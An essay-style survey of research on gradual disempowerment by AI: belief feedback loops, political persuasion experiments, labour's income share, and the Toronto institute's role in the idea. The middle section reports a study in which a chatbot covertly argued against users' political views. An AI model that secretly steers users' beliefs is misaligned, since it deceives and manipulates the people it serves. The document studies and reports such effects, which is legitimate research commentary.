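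They began with a mathematical model in which people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own imperfect observations and also listens to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. The problem is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They count their own opinion twice, the AI learns this more confident opinion, and the cycle continues. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

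n × a × b > 1.

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everybody eventually finds the truth. But the model leaves out conversations between people and assumes that nobody learns to discount the repetition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI's own sources of knowledge could pull beliefs back towards the truth, and that people may trust each source less as the group grows.

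In a simulation, 100 AI agents playing people repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" about four contentious topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group converged on a view close to one extreme. This shows that the loop can work with beliefs expressed in ordinary language, but AI agents may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

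The researchers then looked for the effect in about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and older versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and measured how closely related they were. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Their main measure turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

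The researchers call the evidence early-stage, which is fair because it is mixed. People who start asking about fewer topics haven't necessarily changed their beliefs, and something else may have changed around the time of the updates. The results give some support to the claim that AI is beginning to affect how culture develops. They don't test the more alarming claim that ideas could spread between machines without people, because people are part of every loop in the data.

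### Covert and open persuasion

If AI could quietly change people's political views, a government or company might weaken democracy without taking away anyone's right to vote. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

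Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people in conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

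The result weakens the idea that whoever controls a popular chatbot can easily steer its users' politics. But people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out that covert arguments are effective when people hear many of them. A company could make the subject come up more often, but it would be more likely to be noticed. If 60% of voters used chatbots that all pushed the same way, even a 1-point shift among them would move the national result by 0.6 points, enough to decide a very close referendum.

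The evidence that AI can persuade people who engage with it openly is much stronger. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which AI changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that there is still no evidence of AI having this effect in the real world. That lack of evidence is a reason to be cautious about the experiments, though covert campaigns would be hard to spot.

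Some of the effect also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 8 points would be left, still far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion achieved.

How much this matters depends on whether people seek out such conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that some people already ask Claude for verdicts on their partners and their own behaviour, and accept them. If people began asking AI how to vote in the same way, the figure for open conversations would be the more relevant one. The main argument about states is the same either way, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work can ignore them even if nobody has manipulated their political views.

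### Workers' share of income

Of the proposed economic indicators, labour's share of income has the best data, and it has continued to fall. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income earned in the American economy in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

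This figure isn't directly comparable with the second-quarter figure of 52.8% from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower series, which also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the share on the bureau's measure at 63.9% in early 2000, so it has fallen by about 11 points since then.

The decline fits the prediction that people will earn a smaller part of what the economy produces, but it began long before modern AI, and unemployment is still relatively low. AI could also lower workers' share without replacing anyone. If an economy produces $100 and workers receive $55, their share is 55%. If chip companies then add $5 of output, almost all of it profit, workers still receive about $55, but their share falls to about 52.4%. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose by about $401 billion in the second quarter of 2026,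 after rising by $74 billion in the first. Some of this growth may come from selling AI, whether or not the buyers have replaced workers with it.

Even if AI were the main cause, the figure wouldn't show who had gained control. A falling labour share fits Davidson's prediction that wealth will become concentrated among human owners just as well as it fits a loss of human control to AI. To tell the two apart, economists would need to know how often those owners can still overrule the systems that manage their companies, and how much AI spends without anyone's approval. For this reason, Kulveit and his co-authors proposed measuring AI's role in major corporate decisions, which labour-share statistics don't cover.

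## What the University of Toronto contributed

When Duvenaud supervised "Who's in Charge?", he held a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies how AI and other powerful technologies affect people. The institute has given the idea of gradual disempowerment a platform and some support, but most of the people who developed it worked elsewhere.

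### The institute under Gillian Hadfield

The business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman made the institute possible with a $100 million gift, the largest in the university's history at the time, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019). Part of the money went towards a new building for researchers and start-ups. The university chose Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and management with a doctorate in economics, as the institute's first director and the first holder of its chair in technology and society.

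Hadfield studies how laws and norms keep people's behaviour in line with what their society wants, and what AI developers could learn from this. In a 2018 paper, she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract covers every situation, so people rely on courts and shared norms to fill the gaps, but an AI that follows its instructions literally has nothing to fill them with.

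Under Hadfield, the Schwartz Reisman Institute worked on new kinds of regulation. Its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) proposes "regulatory markets", which would make more use of private firms to audit and certify technology. For instance, social media companies build their own filters for hate and misinformation, mostly out of public view, and the institute wanted independent organisations to build such filters too, under democratic oversight.

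The plan also mentions the growing wealth and power of technology companies and the danger that automation will disrupt employment on a mass scale. So the institute was already interested in some of the problems that worry Duvenaud. But it expected better regulation to solve them, and it relied on democratic governments to hold the regulators accountable. Gradual disempowerment is partly about what happens if those governments no longer have a reason to listen to their citizens.

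### The two chairs

Hadfield stepped down as director in December 2023, and her term as chair ended the following June. The university then divided her roles among three people with technical backgrounds. David Lie, who works on computer security, became director for four years, and Duvenaud and Roger Grosse each received a five-year chair, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). All three terms began on 1 July 2024.

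The appointments also changed the institute's emphasis. In 2021 its leaders had expected to take on biotechnology in their second five years. Lie instead named AI safety a top priority, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. He wanted the university to be the main place in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for research and discussion on the subject.

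Duvenaud and Grosse were both working at Anthropic when the university appointed them. Grosse works there on training data attribution, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*. This research traces a model's behavior to the training examples that most influenced it, which could help a developer find out why it misbehaves. Duvenaud now mostly studies what could go wrong for people even if models behave as their developers intended.

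Duvenaud's résumé lists 500,000 Canadian dollars for the Schwartz Reisman chair, or $100,000 a year if the money covers the whole term. It also lists $750,000 in 2021 and again in 2026 for a chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so the Schwartz Reisman chair is not his largest source of research money. Grants of this kind often pay for students, staff and travel, but the university didn't say in its announcements of the appointments what this one covers.

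They don't set out any formal duties either. The institute's agreement with its donors includes targets, but only for the institute as a whole. Within three years, its scholars were supposed to be producing 50 papers and one book a year, with at least ten of these publications bringing together a scientist and someone from the social sciences or humanities.

Lie expected the two chairs to help set the institute's research agenda and share its findings with the world. Duvenaud told the University of Toronto that he wanted the institute to be a "centre of gravity" where academics, companies and officials could meet. Its members would host visitors and work with lawyers and economists, so that they would be credible advisers by the time governments had to make decisions about AI. He could have met all these expectations by continuing to work on tests for dangerous models, so the decision to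 concentrate on gradual disempowerment appears to have been his own.

### What the institute supported

Duvenaud gave a keynote on gradual disempowerment at the institute's conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, in May 2025. The institute had designed the first of these conferences to get AI researchers talking with people from other fields. That suited a thesis about economics and politics whose authors mostly work on AI. Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist and associate director of the institute, moderated the session. The programme also included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a doctorate from Toronto and whose account of "accumulative" risk came out a year before the 2025 paper.

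Two months later the institute supported the first post-AGI workshop in Vancouver, though its published account of the day doesn't give an amount. Duvenaud's three fellow organisers, all from outside Toronto, were his co-authors on the 2025 paper. Only one of the 13 speakers on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's list, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, came from the university. The institute's list of planned speakers for the San Diego workshop that December included Wil Cunningham, who works at both Google DeepMind and Toronto.

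Duvenaud told the university in 2024 that he wanted the institute to engage with academics from many disciplines. The workshops brought him into contact with the social scientists he had hoped to reach, but at least in Vancouver, few of them were his colleagues at the university.

### Who developed the idea

The six authors of the 2025 paper gave these affiliations:

| Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|
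| Jan Kulveit | ACS research group, Charles University, Prague |
| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and the ACS group |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus |
| David Krueger | Mila, University of Montreal |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto |

Kulveit and Douglas contributed equally as lead authors, and Kulveit is the corresponding author. Two of the six authors belonged to the Prague group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS). The group's name fits the paper's approach, which treats economies and states as systems that can be more or less aligned with people.

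In machine learning, the last author is often the senior researcher who supervised the project. This convention is most informative when everyone works in the same laboratory, but nobody else on the paper worked at Toronto, so Duvenaud's place as last author doesn't show how much of the argument came from him. He told 80,000 Hours that Kulveit pushed for the section on culture and developed its thesis, and Wiblin called that section the most original of the three.

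The paper's acknowledgements list seven people but no funder or institute. Kulveit and colleagues also disclose that they used Claude and ChatGPT to help with writing and editing.

Many of the ideas are older than the collaboration. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined groups of automated companies forming a self-sufficient part of the economy. Two years later, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to protect their property. Krueger had been working on related problems since at least 2020, when he and Andrew Critch urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

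Apart from Duvenaud's own work, Toronto's clearest intellectual contribution is MacInnes's work on how competition shapes states, which the paper cites. But this idea came partly from outside the university. MacInnes's collaborator Allan Dafoe had argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose, even when their members all seem free to choose otherwise.

The timing also suggests that the institute didn't prompt Duvenaud's interest. He took up the chair about seven months before the paper came out, but he had already described similar fears to Vael Gates in 2022. He had been a faculty affiliate of the institute since 2020, so he may have picked up some of Hadfield's interest in institutions, though he doesn't credit her in his account of why he changed subject.

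The framing owes much more to the six authors and a scattered research community than to Toronto. The university probably contributed most by employing Duvenaud. It gave him a permanent job that didn't depend on an AI company's priorities, and it let him spend sixteen months at one such company before he changed subject. That support is valuable, but universities also give it to professors whose ideas they had no part in.

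### Duvenaud as an advocate

Duvenaud has done much to publicise the idea of gradual disempowerment. His résumé lists seven podcast interviews between March 2025 and May 2026, including one on *Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast. In September 2025 he and another scholar asked in The Economist whether democracy could survive if AI did all the jobs. He also spoke to a reading group at Google DeepMind, a meeting of think tanks that advise the G7 governments, and a law school seminar.

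In December 2025 he appeared on another podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. The topics included how property rights could erode and why AI alignment might become unpopular.

Duvenaud spoke publicly about AI risk before he had the chair. In 2023 he gave interviews to the BBC and Canadian radio about an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The chair may have made editors and hosts take him more seriously, but there is no sign that the institute arranged or paid for this work.

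His advice to the Canadian government is closer to what the university said it wanted. In 2025 he served on a federal advisory group on safe and secure AI, and Lie is also a member. His membership isn't evidence that the government adopted any of his proposals, and the group's remit is much broader than gradual disempowerment.

### His later research

In 2026 Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit wrote "The artificial self" with three other researchers. The paper is about AI identity, or what counts as a single AI, which is much less obvious than what counts as a single person. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, play different characters in them, and be replaced by a new version a few months later. A user might think of the AI as the character, while its developer thinks of it as the model.

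Whether each copy of an AI model counts separately has practical consequences for gradual disempowerment. Suppose a country gives every resident an equal share of AI profits and later extends the right to some AI systems. A company could then add a million claimants in an afternoon by running more copies of a model, unless all the copies counted as one resident. Rules about ownership and voting would raise the same problem.

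Duvenaud also co-wrote "A definition of AGI" (2025) with a large group led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, which they divide into ten kinds of ability, such as reasoning and memory. Researchers can test AI systems against this definition, which makes predictions about AGI easier to check. But how fast people lose their economic role also depends on what AI costs and whether companies trust it, so a high score on these tests wouldn't show that disempowerment was near.

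The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is less closely connected to the thesis. Duvenaud lists himself as an author on his résumé, which shortens the author list and doesn't describe his role. The report is a collective survey of the evidence on AI risks in general, so his authorship isn't evidence that his co-authors endorse his views on gradual disempowerment.

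Duvenaud's language model talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, is connected to this agenda mainly by his hope that better forecasts will help rivals cooperate. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) doesn't mention disempowerment. Its stated aims are to study how well models predict the future, whether they can come up with inventions made after their training data ends, and how far they can go beyond what they have read. For example, talkie has written a few very short computer programs after seeing examples, although its training text predates digital computers. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, provided the money and computing power.

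The researchers trained talkie on 260 billion tokens, or words and pieces of words, from English texts published before 1931. They then took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how surprising the model found them. If the model gives probability p to a description that is b bytes long, its surprise is

−log₂(p) / b.

For a 100-byte description, a rise in surprise from 1.0 to 1.2 means that exact text is about a million times less likely under the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

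This is a long way from the forecaster Duvenaud wants. The test measures how well the model predicts what happened, but a government considering a treaty would need to know what would happen with and without it. Some of talkie's apparent foresight may also come from later texts. It has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some such texts got past the team's filters into its training data. Levine and colleagues are building better filters and planned to train much larger models, which will need more text from the period and therefore more checking for anachronisms.
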